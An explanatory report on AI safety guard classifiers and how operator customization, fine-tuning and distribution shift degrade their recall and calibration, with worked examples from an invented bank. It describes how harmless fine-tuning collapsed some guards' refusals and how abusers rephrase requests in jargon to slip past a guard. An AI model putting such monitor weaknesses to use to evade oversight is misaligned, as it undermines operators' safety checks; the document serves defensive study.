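# What happens to safety classifiers when operators customize them to their own traffic

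## What is a guard model, and what does it mean to customize one?

A guard model is a classifier that labels each message to or from an AI system as safe or harmful. Most guard models are small language models, with 0.1 to 12 billion parameters (the numbers, or weights, that training adjusts). Companies such as Meta, Alibaba and Mistral AI publish guards that anyone can download. An operator, meaning an organisation that runs a guard in its own product, can use the released guard as it is or alter it. The smallest Qwen3Guard, from Alibaba's AI group Qwen, had about 1.3 million downloads in a month, according to its model card.

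Operators customize guards because their traffic rarely looks like the developer's training data. A customized guard usually does better on the messages its operator sees every day. But it may do worse on harms the operator rarely sees, produce scores that no longer mean what they did before customization, and miss disguised requests. These problems may not appear in the figures the operator checks first.

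### What goes in and what comes out

Meta's Llama Guard set the pattern that most later guards follow. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on inputs with four parts: a numbered list of harm categories with descriptions, an instruction to judge either the user's message or the assistant's reply, the conversation itself, and the required output format. The output starts with "safe" or "unsafe", and "unsafe" is followed by a line listing the codes of the violated categories.

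Qwen3Guard, which comes in sizes of 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters, has a third label, "controversial", in addition to "safe" and "unsafe". The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) defines "unsafe" as harmful in most scenarios, "safe" as harmless in most scenarios, and "controversial" as content whose harmfulness depends on the context or the application. The operator decides whether controversial messages count as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). A typical output is two short lines, "Safety: Unsafe" and "Categories: Violent".

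Mistral's Shieldstral, a 3-billion-parameter guard from the summer of 2026, has no fixed categories. It treats moderation as a yes/no question (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026, *Shieldstral*). The input has one field for context and strictness, one for a question such as "Does this content promote violence?", and one for the text or image to judge. The output is a single token (a word or piece of a word), "yes" or "no". Other recent guards that take the operator's written policy as input answer several policy questions in one pass. Examples include PolicyLM (Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak, 2026, *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models*) and CoPE-B-S1 (Zentropi, 2026, *Meet CoPE-B-S1*).

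### From a label to a score, and from a score to a decision

Before a language model emits a token, it computes a raw number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. To get a score from Shieldstral, the operator keeps only the logits for "yes" and "no" and converts them into a probability:

$$s = \frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}} + e^{z_{\text{no}}}}$$

The score depends only on the difference between the two logits. If "yes" has a logit of 2.0 and "no" has 0.5, the score is about 0.82; if the two are equal, it is 0.5. Llama Guard's score comes from its first output token in much the same way.

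The guard flags a message if its score is at least the threshold, usually written τ. *OpenGuardrails* (Wang and Li, 2025) offers presets of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. A lower threshold catches more borderline harm but also flags more harmless messages. Wang and Li conclude that operators cannot tune Qwen3Guard's threshold continuously, because its output begins with the fixed text "Safety:" and the probability of the *first* token therefore carries no information about the label. That conclusion seems too strong, because the label word comes right after the fixed text, and an operator who runs the model on its own machines could in principle read the probabilities there.

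Many developers and testers use a threshold of 0.5 by default, with little justification except that it is the midpoint. When *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) tried a range of thresholds on Southeast Asian material, ShieldGemma 9B and Llama Guard 3 8B best balanced missed harms against false alarms near 0.1. The decision also doesn't have to be binary. The guard for Bangla in *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026) refuses prompts with an unsafe score of 0.43 or higher, sends prompts to review if the model's confidence in its label is too low, and allows everything else. A second setting, for operators who want to catch more unsafe prompts, lowers the refusal threshold to 0.35.

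The formula does not guarantee that a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of harm. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) measured the average gap between scores and observed frequencies of harm on held-out tests, and found 9.5 percentage points for Llama Guard 3 8B and 25.8 for Granite Guardian 3.0 2B.

### An invented bank and four numbers

Imagine a bank whose AI assistant receives 1,000,000 messages a month, of which 1,000 are harmful. Most of the harmful ones ask for help with fraud. The bank runs a released guard, and in a typical month the results are these:

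| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful messages that the guard flags, here 900 of 1,000, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless messages that it flags, here 9,990 of 999,000, or 1%. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are harmful, here 900 of 10,890, or about 8%. Prevalence is the share of all messages that are harmful, here 0.1%.

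A precision of 8% sounds dreadful, since eleven of every twelve alarms are false. Yet the guard itself may be quite good. Harmless messages outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1, so even a 1% error rate on the harmless ones swamps the real catches. With recall *r*, false-positive rate *f* and prevalence *π*,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

If half of the messages were harmful, the same guard with the same recall and false-positive rate would have a precision of 98.9%. The share of harmful messages in developers' own data is often closer to half than to the bank's share. For example, about 48% of the 13,997 prompts that Inan and colleagues labelled were harmful.

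F1, the figure that most guard developers publish, has the same problem. It is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only when both are high. The bank's guard would have an F1 of 0.94 on the half-harmful test and 0.15 on the bank's traffic. Plain accuracy is an even worse guide, because the guard labels 99.0% of the bank's messages correctly, while one that flagged nothing would label 99.9% correctly.

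Now suppose the bank lowers its threshold, which raises recall to 95% and the false-positive rate to 3%. The guard catches 50 more harmful messages a month and flags 19,980 more harmless ones, about 400 for each extra catch. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the 50 messages are and what happens to a customer whose message the guard flags. This trade-off gives an operator reason to want a better guard instead of a different threshold.

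### Why operators customize, and what they can change

Operators also customize guard models because they disagree, often for good reasons, about what is harmful. Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) gives the example of content that is fine in a tool for cybersecurity research but harmful on a mental-health platform. The definition of harmful also varies between public test sets. On the prompts of one, Aegis, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard has an F1 of 91.4 (out of 100) in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On another, ToxicChat, it has 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. The two modes use the same weights and differ only in how they treat "controversial" content, so which mode is better depends on the test set.

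Specialized vocabulary is a third motive for customizing a guard. In finance, a "haircut" is a reduction in the value that a bank assigns to an asset, to allow for risk. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for ways to obscure high haircuts in asset evaluations, which would make the assets look safer than they are. A general guard has probably had little training on such language, and the request contains no violent, sexual or obviously criminal words. The invented bank would want its guard to flag this request, but not the many customers and staff who ask what a haircut is.

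An operator has five main things to change, from the lightest intervention to the heaviest:

- The threshold. Every message keeps its score and only the cut-off moves, so the guard cannot learn what a haircut is this way.
- The policy text, in guards that take one as input. The weights stay fixed, but the scores change because the input does.
- Added LoRA weights. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the original ones frozen. The extra weights still alter the output for any message, including messages unlike those in the operator's data. Removing them restores the released guard.
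- All the weights. In full fine-tuning the operator continues training on its own labelled messages, and any number in the network may change.
- The starting point. The operator can set the released guard aside, go back to the general language model underneath it (the base model), and train a new guard from there. The new guard then has only the safety examples that the operator supplies.

Changing the policy text can partly adapt a guard model to an operator's policy. On OpenAI's moderation test set, Inan and colleagues measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises performance over all thresholds and is 1 for a perfect classifier. Llama Guard scored 0.837 with its original categories, 0.847 with OpenAI's categories in the input, and 0.872 when the input also included descriptions and two to four examples per category. Shieldstral's developers try to make this kind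 of customization easier, and the guard's model card, Mistral AI's *Shieldstral 1.0 3B*, advises operators to put one policy in each question.

Training customizes a guard further, and starting from a released guard reduces the data needed. Inan and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama Guard on ToxicChat, whose prompts come from real conversations with AI systems. Llama Guard fine-tuned on 20% of the training data performed about as well as its base model fine-tuned on all of it. This would save a lot of money for a bank that must pay people to label messages, which is why few operators would choose to start from the base model.

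LoRA seems to perform about as well as full fine-tuning on the task being trained. When Calvi and colleagues compared the two, full fine-tuning scored slightly higher on one validation set (an F1 of 87.8 against 87.1) and LoRA slightly higher on another (84.4 against 83.9). They were building a guard from a base model, though, so the comparison does not show which method better preserves what a released guard can already do.

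Fine-tuning can also make a guard more lenient even if the threshold stays the same. The Qwen Team report that when they doubled the proportion of safe examples in a balanced training set, the model moved some borderline messages from unsafe to safe. (Their later description of the strict and loose training mixes reverses this effect, apparently by mistake.) The bank's raw traffic has 999 safe messages for every harmful one, so training on it without rebalancing would shift the mix much further than doubling did.

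### Three comparisons behind the word "degrade"

If someone at the bank says the guard has degraded, they may mean that the released guard, with its weights unchanged, does worse on new traffic than on old. Llama Guard's area under the precision-recall curve was 0.945 on prompts from its developers' own test set and 0.626 on ToxicChat. Part of that gap comes from unfamiliar messages and part from different rules about what counts as harmful. The area also depends on how common harmful messages are in each test set, so the two figures do not isolate any one cause. A drop like this is a reason to customize the guard, and customization can't have caused it because none has happened yet.

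Alternatively, the claim might compare the customized guard with the released guard on local traffic. This test is the easiest for operators to run, since they hold the data, and the one a fine-tuned guard is most likely to pass. Llama Guard, for example, improved on ToxicChat after training on it. If a customized guard does worse even here, there is a problem with the labels or the training, and the bank should notice it fairly soon.

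The remaining comparison sets the same two guards against each other on harms that local data rarely contain. Say that 970 of the bank's 1,000 harmful messages concern fraud and other familiar abuses, and that 30 concern everything else, such as threats, weapons and suicide. The bank fine-tunes its guard, with these invented results:

| Harmful messages in a month | Released guard flags | Customized guard flags |
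|---|---:|---:|
| 970 of familiar kinds | 873 (90%) | 941 (97%) |
| 30 of rare kinds | 27 (90%) | 15 (50%) |
| All 1,000 | 900 (90%) | 956 (95.6%) |

Overall recall rises by more than five points, so the bank's dashboard would show an improvement, even though the guard now misses 15 of the 30 rare messages instead of 3. If the bank checked a random sample of 100 harmful messages, it would expect only three to be of the rare kinds, too few to tell 90% recall from 50%.

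A mild version of this split appeared when Mistral developed Shieldstral. Calvi and colleagues trained one version on public safety data and another on the same data plus 4.4 million generated examples that drew finer distinctions between harms. On a validation set that tested such distinctions, the added data raised F1 from 61.1 to 84.4 and recall from 46% to 95%. On Aegis v2, a more conventional safety test, F1 fell from 88.5 to 87.1 and recall from 86.2% to 84.3%. Those losses are small, but Mistral kept all of its public data in the training mix. An operator who fine-tunes only on local traffic doesn't have that data to help limit the losses.

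## What do theories of distribution shift predict when traffic changes?

A guard model can become less accurate even if its weights don't change, because its error rates also depend on the messages it classifies. The theory of distribution shift covers classifiers trained on one population of examples and used on another. It mainly helps operators distinguish problems they can fix with arithmetic from those that need new labels.

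### Three ways for traffic to change

Write *x* for a message and *y* for its correct label, with 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. The joint distribution *p*(*x*, *y*) gives the frequency of every combination of message and label, and it factors in two ways:

$$p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x) = p(y)\,p(x \mid y)$$

Here *p*(*x*) is the mix of messages, and *p*(*y* | *x*) is the chance that a given message is harmful under the rules in force. That chance need not be 0 or 1, because people with different aims send the same words and labellers disagree. *p*(*y* = 1) is the prevalence of harmful messages, and *p*(*x* | *y*) describes what harmful and harmless messages look like.

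*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) uses this factoring to define covariate shift, where *p*(*x*) changes but *p*(*y* | *x*) does not, and label shift, where *p*(*y*) changes but *p*(*x* | *y*) does not. Policy shift is a change in *p*(*y* | *x*), either because the operator's rules differ from the developer's or because the operator has revised its own. The machine-learning literature, including the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), usually calls this concept shift.

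At a fixed threshold τ, recall is the chance that a harmful message scores at least τ, so it depends only on the guard and what harmful messages look like. Similarly, the false-positive rate depends only on the guard and what harmless messages look like. Label shift changes only the prevalence of harmful messages, so it leaves both rates unchanged but changes precision, which also depends on prevalence.

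| | What changes | What stays | Share of traffic flagged | Recall and false-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label shift | $p(y)$ | $p(x \mid y)$ | changes | unchanged | changes |
| Covariate shift | $p(x)$ | $p(y \mid x)$ | usually changes | usually change | usually changes |
| Policy shift alone | $p(y \mid x)$ | $p(x)$ | unchanged | usually change | usually changes |

### Label shift: the same guard at a different prevalence

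Suppose the bank's guard has a recall of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.02, double the rate in the earlier example. By the formula in the previous section, its precision is 97.8% on a developer's test set in which half the messages are harmful, but 4.3% on the bank's traffic. Precision falls even though the guard separates harmful messages from harmless ones equally well in both places.

Prevalence also changes what a score means. If the guard's scores were accurate on the half-harmful data, the messages it scored at 0.9 included nine harmful ones for every harmless one. At the bank, harmless messages are 999 times as common as harmful ones, so the ratio becomes 9 to 999 and the chance of harm is 9/1,008, or about 0.009.

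The general rule comes from Bayes' theorem. The odds of harm, *s*/(1 − *s*), are the product of how much more typical the message is of harmful traffic than of harmless traffic, *p*(*x* | 1)/*p*(*x* | 0), and the odds set by prevalence, π/(1 − π). Label shift leaves the ratio of typicality alone, so the operator divides out the old prevalence odds and multiplies in the new ones:

$$\frac{s'}{1-s'} = \frac{s}{1-s} \times \frac{\pi'}{1-\pi'} \times \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

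In *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (2002), Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker tested this correction on a small neural network they had trained on artificial data with two equally common classes. When one class made up 10% of the test data, the correction raised accuracy from 90.1% to 94.0%.

For a guard like Shieldstral, whose score depends on the difference between two logits, correcting for a drop in prevalence from 50% to 0.1% means subtracting 6.9 from that difference. The correction has the same effect on decisions as changing the threshold. It doesn't change the ranking of messages, so a harmful message that the guard ranks below thousands of harmless ones stays below them. A corrected score of 0.5 corresponds to an original score of 0.999. If the bank would accept 400 false alarms to catch one more harmful message, it should flag every message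 with a corrected score above about 0.0025, or an original score above about 0.71.

*Fear Is Not Always Fear* (2026) tested text emotion classifiers on datasets they weren't trained on. It measured their extra Brier error (the mean squared gap between score and outcome) compared with a classifier trained on the new dataset. Correcting for the known prevalences cut the extra error from 0.112 to 0.055 on average and helped in 28 of 30 cases. About half of the extra error therefore came from differences in prevalence, and the rest came from causes that this correction can't address.

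The same formula sometimes recovers none of the lost performance. *MASH-Bench* (2026) applied it to classifiers of mass-shooting risk after moving them to records from another source. Even with the true class proportions supplied, recall for the highest risk class stayed at zero in every run, because the scores no longer separated that class from the others.

The correction also needs the prevalence in the training data, which a guard's developer may not publish. That number doesn't exist for a model that applies a new policy without training on it. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) instead uses the model's average prediction on a set of development examples. This is a reasonable substitute, but any bias in the model's scores will also bias the average.

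### Estimating prevalence from the flags

An operator rarely knows the prevalence in its own traffic either. Under label shift it can work backwards from the flag rate *F*, the share of all messages that the guard flags. Flags come from harmful messages at the recall *r* and from harmless ones at the false-positive rate *f*, so

$$F = r\pi + f(1-\pi) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \pi = \frac{F-f}{r-f}$$

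With 20,880 flags in a million messages, the bank gets (0.02088 − 0.02) / (0.9 − 0.02), or 0.1%, which is right. Lipton and colleagues extend the method to any number of categories and prove that it converges on the true proportions if label shift holds, every category in the new traffic occurs in the old data, and the classifier's outputs differ enough between categories (with two categories, *r* must not equal *f*). The method is attractive for guards because it doesn't require calibrated scores.

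When harm is rare, the estimate is very sensitive to small errors in the assumed false-positive rate. Suppose the true rate is 0.021 and the bank believes it is 0.02. The guard now flags 21,879 messages, and the formula gives a prevalence of 0.21%, more than double the truth. If the true rate is 0.019, the estimate is negative. The bank would have to label about 75,000 harmless messages to know a false-positive rate near 0.02 to within 0.001 with 95% confidence, and even then it could not tell a prevalence of 0.1% from one of 0.2%.

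Pinterest has used an estimator of this kind. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system in which a language model labels a daily sample of what users saw. They calculate that at a prevalence of 0.1%, a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of the measured violations false. Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected prevalence and applies the estimator's correction once the false-positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured prevalence. It measures the model's error rates on samples drawn the same way as the daily sample, because a validation set chosen for convenience misstates them when risky or widely viewed content is harder to label.

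Saerens and colleagues proposed an expectation-maximisation (EM) method that uses the scores, not just the flags. It starts from the training prevalence, corrects every score, takes the average corrected score as the new prevalence, and repeats until the estimate stops changing. In their artificial test, EM estimated 14.7% when the true share was 10%, and the flag-based formula estimated 18.1%. When the true share was 90%, EM estimated 85.6% and the formula 80.9%. They had measured the network's error rates on its own training data, where it presumably made fewer mistakes. That would make the flag-based estimates too high at 10% and too low at 90%, as they observed.

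Recent results give more reason to be cautious about EM. In *Fear Is Not Always Fear*, EM slightly increased the extra error, from 0.112 to 0.122, on the same data where using the known prevalences had halved it. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* points out that EM doesn't reliably converge on the true prevalence if the model is miscalibrated, as Llama Guard 3 and Granite Guardian are.

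Detecting that *something* has changed is much easier. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) found that a chi-square test comparing the frequencies of predicted labels before and after detected 95–99% of streams with changed class proportions. Detectors that monitored the model's confidence or its internal representations missed all of them. For the bank, a doubling of prevalence from 0.1% to 0.2% would raise the flag rate from 2.088% to 2.176%, a difference that would be clear in a million messages. But a rise in the false-positive rate from 2% to 2.09% would produce about the same flag rate, so the bank couldn't tell from the alarm whether criminal messages had become more common or the classifier was wrongly flagging more harmless ones.

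### Covariate shift: when the mix of messages changes

Now suppose that harmful requests to the bank come in two styles. The guard catches 95% of those in plain language and 50% of those in financial jargon, such as the request to obscure high haircuts. If 80% of harmful requests are plain, recall is

$$0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.50 = 0.86$$

If the bank opens the assistant to its trading desk and the mix reverses, recall falls to 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.50, or 0.59, even though no message's label or score has changed. Recall falls because it is an average over kinds of message, weighted by the traffic mix. The false-positive rate is also a weighted average, and a guard that handles jargon poorly will probably flag more of the harmless questions about haircuts too.

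A change like this also biases the prevalence estimate. Suppose prevalence stays at 0.1% and the false-positive rate at 0.02, while the bank still assumes a recall of 0.86. The formula then returns 0.068%. Harmful traffic would appear to have fallen by about a third because the guard was missing more of it.

The standard remedy is importance weighting. The operator gives each old example a weight equal to how much more common it is in the new traffic than in the old, and then averages as usual:

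$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{local}}[\ell(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[w(x)\,\ell(x,y)], \qquad w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{local}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)}$$

ℓ is the quantity the operator wants to average, such as a training loss or an error count. In the bank's example, harmful requests in plain language get a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, and those in jargon get 0.8/0.2 = 4. Applying these weights to the old test results reproduces the new recall of 0.59 without new labels.

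In 2000, Shimodaira proved the classic result about training with such weights in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*. If the model is too simple to be right everywhere, this ratio is the best choice of weight for the new population in large samples. Otherwise, the weights are unnecessary.

Weighting works only if the old and new messages overlap. If the developer's data contained no financial jargon, no weighting could correct for its absence. Thin overlap leaves little usable information. By the usual formula for effective sample size, the 1,000 weighted examples in the 80/20 example carry about as much information as 308 unweighted ones. If jargon made up only 1% of the old data, each jargon example would need a weight of 80, and the 1,000 examples would be equivalent to about 16. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*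 (2026) discusses a common compromise, which is to raise the weights to a power between 0 and 1. This reduces noise but gives up some of the correction.

Real text makes this harder, because nobody can write down *p*(*x*) for a message. Operators can instead train a second model to tell old messages from new ones and convert its predictions into weights. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) did this with the embeddings (internal numerical summaries of each message) of four safety classifiers. For three of the four, the second model separated old messages from new ones perfectly. Every weight then fell to the minimum the method allowed, so the reweighting had no effect, and no error message appeared.

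Compressing the embeddings to 32 numbers helped in Leong's test on traffic that had changed over time. The share of candidate label sets that included the correct label rose by 33 percentage points for Llama Guard and 20.5 for ShieldGemma. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) also had its best average accuracy over six datasets when it computed weights in a smaller learned space. But compression discards information, and *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that any numerical representation of text leaves something out. A harmful message and a harmless one can then have the same representation, and the covariate-shift assumption can fail for the representation even if it holds for the text.

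### Do the weights survive training?

Even correct importance weights may have little effect on a large network. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs with class weights from 256:1 to 1:256. The class weights affected predictions early in training, but after enough passes through the data, networks trained with very different class weights labelled about the same share of images as dogs. The effect also faded when they fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to recognise paraphrases. Penalising large network weights (L2 regularisation) partly restored the effect, but dropout, another common form of regularisation, did not.

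This happens because a large network can fit every training example, which leaves no errors for the weights to trade off. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this by treating a weight of 3 as three copies of the same example. If training ends at the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the two classes, extra copies of a point don't move that boundary. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) proves that when a linear model can separate the classes, weights change how quickly training approaches the boundary but not where it ends. When the classes overlap, the weights still affect the result.

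Wang and colleagues argue that weights lose their influence because of the usual loss function, cross-entropy, and not because of large networks as such. Cross-entropy shrinks exponentially as a network becomes more confident. With a loss that shrinks more slowly, the weights kept their influence, and test accuracy was up to 9% better than with weighted cross-entropy. In *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) reached a more pessimistic conclusion about a wider class of methods, including ones that change the weights during training. They found that regularisation helps only when it is strong enough to noticeably worsen the fit to the training data, though they also say that new loss functions might help. An operator who stops training after one or two passes over the data may still get some benefit from weights, but it would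 be unwise to assume so without training an unweighted copy for comparison.

### A bound on the error after a shift

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, asked what an operator can guarantee about a classifier on new traffic without assuming a particular kind of shift. Their answer, leaving out a term that shrinks as the samples grow, is

$$\varepsilon_{\text{local}}(h) \le \varepsilon_{\text{old}}(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(D_{\text{old}}, D_{\text{local}}) + \lambda$$

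The error of a classifier *h* on local traffic is at most its error on the old data, plus a measure of how much the old and local messages differ, plus the lowest combined error that any single classifier of the same kind could achieve on both.

Any two classifiers in the model family $\mathcal{H}$ disagree on some fraction of the old messages and some fraction of the local ones. The middle term, half of *d*, is the largest difference between those two fractions for any pair. The operator can estimate it without labels, roughly by training a classifier to tell old messages from local ones. The last term, λ, is the smallest total error, old plus local, that any single classifier in the family could achieve. If λ is large, no classifier in the family does well on both. Ben-David and colleagues use the example of a spam filter moved to a new user, which should work if people broadly agree on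 what spam is.

For a guard, the bound is more useful as a list of what can go wrong than as a numerical limit on error. Suppose the old error is 3%, half the divergence is 10% and λ is 2%. The bound then guarantees that the bank's guard mislabels at most 15% of messages. Since only 0.1% of the bank's messages are harmful, a guard that missed all of them could still satisfy the guarantee.

λ can't be measured without labels from the new traffic. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example that shows how much this matters. The old inputs are numbers between −1 and 0, and the upper half are positive. The new inputs are numbers between 1 and 2, and the lower half are positive. One simple rule, "positive between −½ and 1½", classifies both sets correctly. A method that tries to make old and new data look alike might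 shift both sets onto the interval from 0 to 1. The inputs then match perfectly, so the divergence is zero, but each point has opposite labels in the two sets. Any classifier's error rates on the two sets now add up to 100%, so one that is perfect on the old data is wrong about every new item.

### Policy shift: the same messages under new rules

Policy shift produces the same problem without any sliding. Suppose the bank decides that questions about splitting cash deposits to stay under a reporting limit are now harmful. It receives 500 of them a month, and its guard, which learned that they were acceptable, flags 25. In a month with the earlier recall of 0.9 and false-positive rate of 0.02, the figures change like this:

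| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---:|---:|
| Messages flagged | 20,880 | 20,880 |
| Harmful messages | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Harmful messages flagged | 900 | 925 |
| Recall | 90.0% | 61.7% |
| False-positive rate | 2.00% | 2.00% |
| Precision | 4.3% | 4.4% |

Recall drops by 28 points and precision rises slightly, even though every message, score and flag is the same as before. Anything the bank computes from unlabelled traffic will therefore be the same under both sets of rules, including the flag-based prevalence estimate, EM, the importance weights (which all equal 1) and the divergence in the bound. Tasche (2023) shows more generally, for estimating class proportions, that unlabelled data can't distinguish two joint distributions with the same mix of inputs.

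A better algorithm does not solve this problem either. Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that similar inputs are not enough for any method to succeed without labels from the new population. There must also be a classifier that does well on both populations. They also found pairs of tasks that look identical in the available data, in which importance weighting greatly improves learning in one task and badly damages it in the other.

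New labels can restore precision after traffic changes, but the system may then answer far fewer requests. *Available Guardrails* (2026) tested classifiers that can decline to answer, using a dataset of user requests that included some outside the system's scope. When out-of-scope requests rose to 30% of traffic, precision fell to 0.753. Reweighting by the exact proportions brought it back to 0.935, but the system then answered only 45.5% of requests. When the correct outcomes changed and the inputs didn't, reweighting couldn't help because there was no change in the inputs to correct for. Fresh labels restored precision to 0.913 after a 5% change, but the system answered roughly half as many requests. After a 10% change, the recalibrated system declined to answer any requests.

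Guards that take a policy as input partly solve this problem. If the policy text counts as part of *x*, a new policy is a new input, and the correct label for a message under a given policy can stay fixed. A policy shift then becomes a covariate shift, which the developer can prepare for by training on many policies. This works only if the guard follows the policy text. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) tested image guards with 28 policy variants and found that existing guards remained brittle when the policy changed.

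### Which assumptions moderation traffic breaks

The choice between label shift and covariate shift often depends on whether the label causes the input or the input causes the label. Lipton and colleagues use disease as an example of label shift. Disease causes symptoms, so an epidemic changes how many people are ill but not what illness looks like. Moderation fits neither model well. A user's intention causes the message, which suggests label shift, but a labeller assigns the label by reading the message under a policy, which suggests covariate shift. Several things can also change at once. A bank that starts to offer cryptocurrency trading could get more fraud, new jargon and new rules in the same week. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) likewise describes two reasons safety classifiers fail, which can occur together: they reflect the policy in their training data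 rather than the operator's, and traffic evolves.

Abusers break the assumptions more fundamentally, because they respond to the guard. The guard described earlier catches 95% of plain harmful requests and 50% of those in jargon. If 1,000 people each send it one harmful request, 800 in plain language and 200 in jargon, 140 get through at first. If half of the 760 people whose plain requests were blocked then try again in jargon, another 190 succeed, for a total of 330. Formally this is still covariate shift, since no correct label has changed, but the guard's own decisions caused the shift and moved traffic towards the messages it handles worst. If the bank reweights or retrains to fit the new mix, people will respond to that guard too, so weights computed from last month's traffic can be out of date as soon as the bank uses them.

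Leong adds switching between languages within a message, ordinary changes in language, and attacks that assemble a harmful request from harmless parts. Labels usually arrive days or weeks late, if at all. In the meantime, a guard whose accuracy had fallen from 95% to 80% would keep returning scores as usual.

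## What happens to recall when a guard model is fine-tuned on local data?

Fine-tuning changes a guard's weights, so it can alter the verdict on any message, including messages involving kinds of harm that never appear in the operator's data. Distribution shift can also change recall, even when the weights stay the same.

Fine-tuned guards usually improve on the data they train on, but results on other data range from a modest gain to a guard that flags nothing. Much of the difference comes from the labels and the choice of harmless examples. The published experiments each cover only part of a good test of the damage, which would fine-tune a released guard on one operator's labelled traffic, set the original and fine-tuned versions to the same false-positive rate, and compare their recall on harms that are rare in that traffic.

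### Harmless instructions and a guard that stopped refusing

The most dramatic result involves no harmful training data. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three guards on 2,000 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions with written answers. The guards were IBM's Granite Guardian 3.0 2B, Meta's Llama Guard 3 8B, and WildGuard, which has about 7 billion parameters. The researchers trained LoRA weights on compressed copies of each guard for three passes over the data.

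Chat models often become less safe after fine-tuning, so there was reason to expect problems with guard models too. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reviews several experiments in which training on harmless data removed some of a chat model's safeguards.

To test the guards, Hossain and colleagues gave each one 20 harmful prompts and searched its output for keywords. They classified each output as a refusal, as compliance, or as ambiguous if it matched neither. The last column of the table shows guards they trained with a protective penalty.

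| Refusal rate on 20 prompts | Released | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned with penalty |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Granite Guardian 3.0 2B | 85% | 0% | 75% |
| WildGuard | 35% | 5% | 20% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 5% | 15% | 25% |

After ordinary fine-tuning, all 20 of Granite Guardian's outputs were ambiguous. Hossain and colleagues compare its fall of 85 percentage points with falls of about 55 points in earlier work on chat models, and conclude that guards are more fragile. They argue this is because a guard concentrates the distinction between harmful and harmless in a few internal directions, so training that disturbs those directions badly damages the guard.

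Hossain and colleagues also measured WildGuard's attack success rate on four public sets of harmful prompts. Fine-tuning raised it from 9.2% to 17.1% overall, with the largest increase on AdvBench (14% to 27%) and the smallest on HarmBench (6.2% to 9.4%). Among the prompt categories, malware and hacking had the largest increase, from 10% to 40%. The percentages suggest that each category had only 10 or 16 prompts, so this increase probably represents three more successful attacks. The paper says that the rate rose in 14 of 22 categories, but its table shows increases in 11.

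### What the refusal test measured

These results are weaker evidence than they seem that fine-tuning on local data lowers recall. Alpaca pairs each instruction with an answer, so training on it teaches a model to answer people rather than label their messages. The hypothetical bank would fine-tune its guard on messages labelled safe or unsafe, in the format the guard already uses. Hossain and colleagues argue that operators specialise guards along with the AI agents they protect. An operator that trained its guard on an agent's unlabelled conversations would run this risk, but that would be an odd way to train a classifier.

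The keyword search is a bigger problem because it looks for refusals, while Llama Guard normally outputs "safe" or "unsafe" followed by category codes. Its score rose from 5% (one of 20 prompts) to 15% (three of 20) after fine-tuning on Alpaca, but that increase doesn't show that the model became safer.

Other tests confirm that these refusal rates do not measure recall. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, tested released guards on 647 bluntly worded harmful requests, with each threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary harmless prompts. Llama Guard 3 flagged 94% of the requests and WildGuard flagged 99%. Hossain and colleagues used different prompts, but that can hardly explain refusal rates of 5% and 35%.

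WildGuard's attack success rate has a similar weakness. Hossain and colleagues used Llama Guard 3 to judge whether each attack had succeeded. That makes sense for a chat model, whose replies can contain harmful content. But a guard fails by labeling a harmful prompt as safe, which a judge looking for harmful content could easily miss. The rise from 9.2% to 17.1% therefore doesn't mean that recall fell by eight points.

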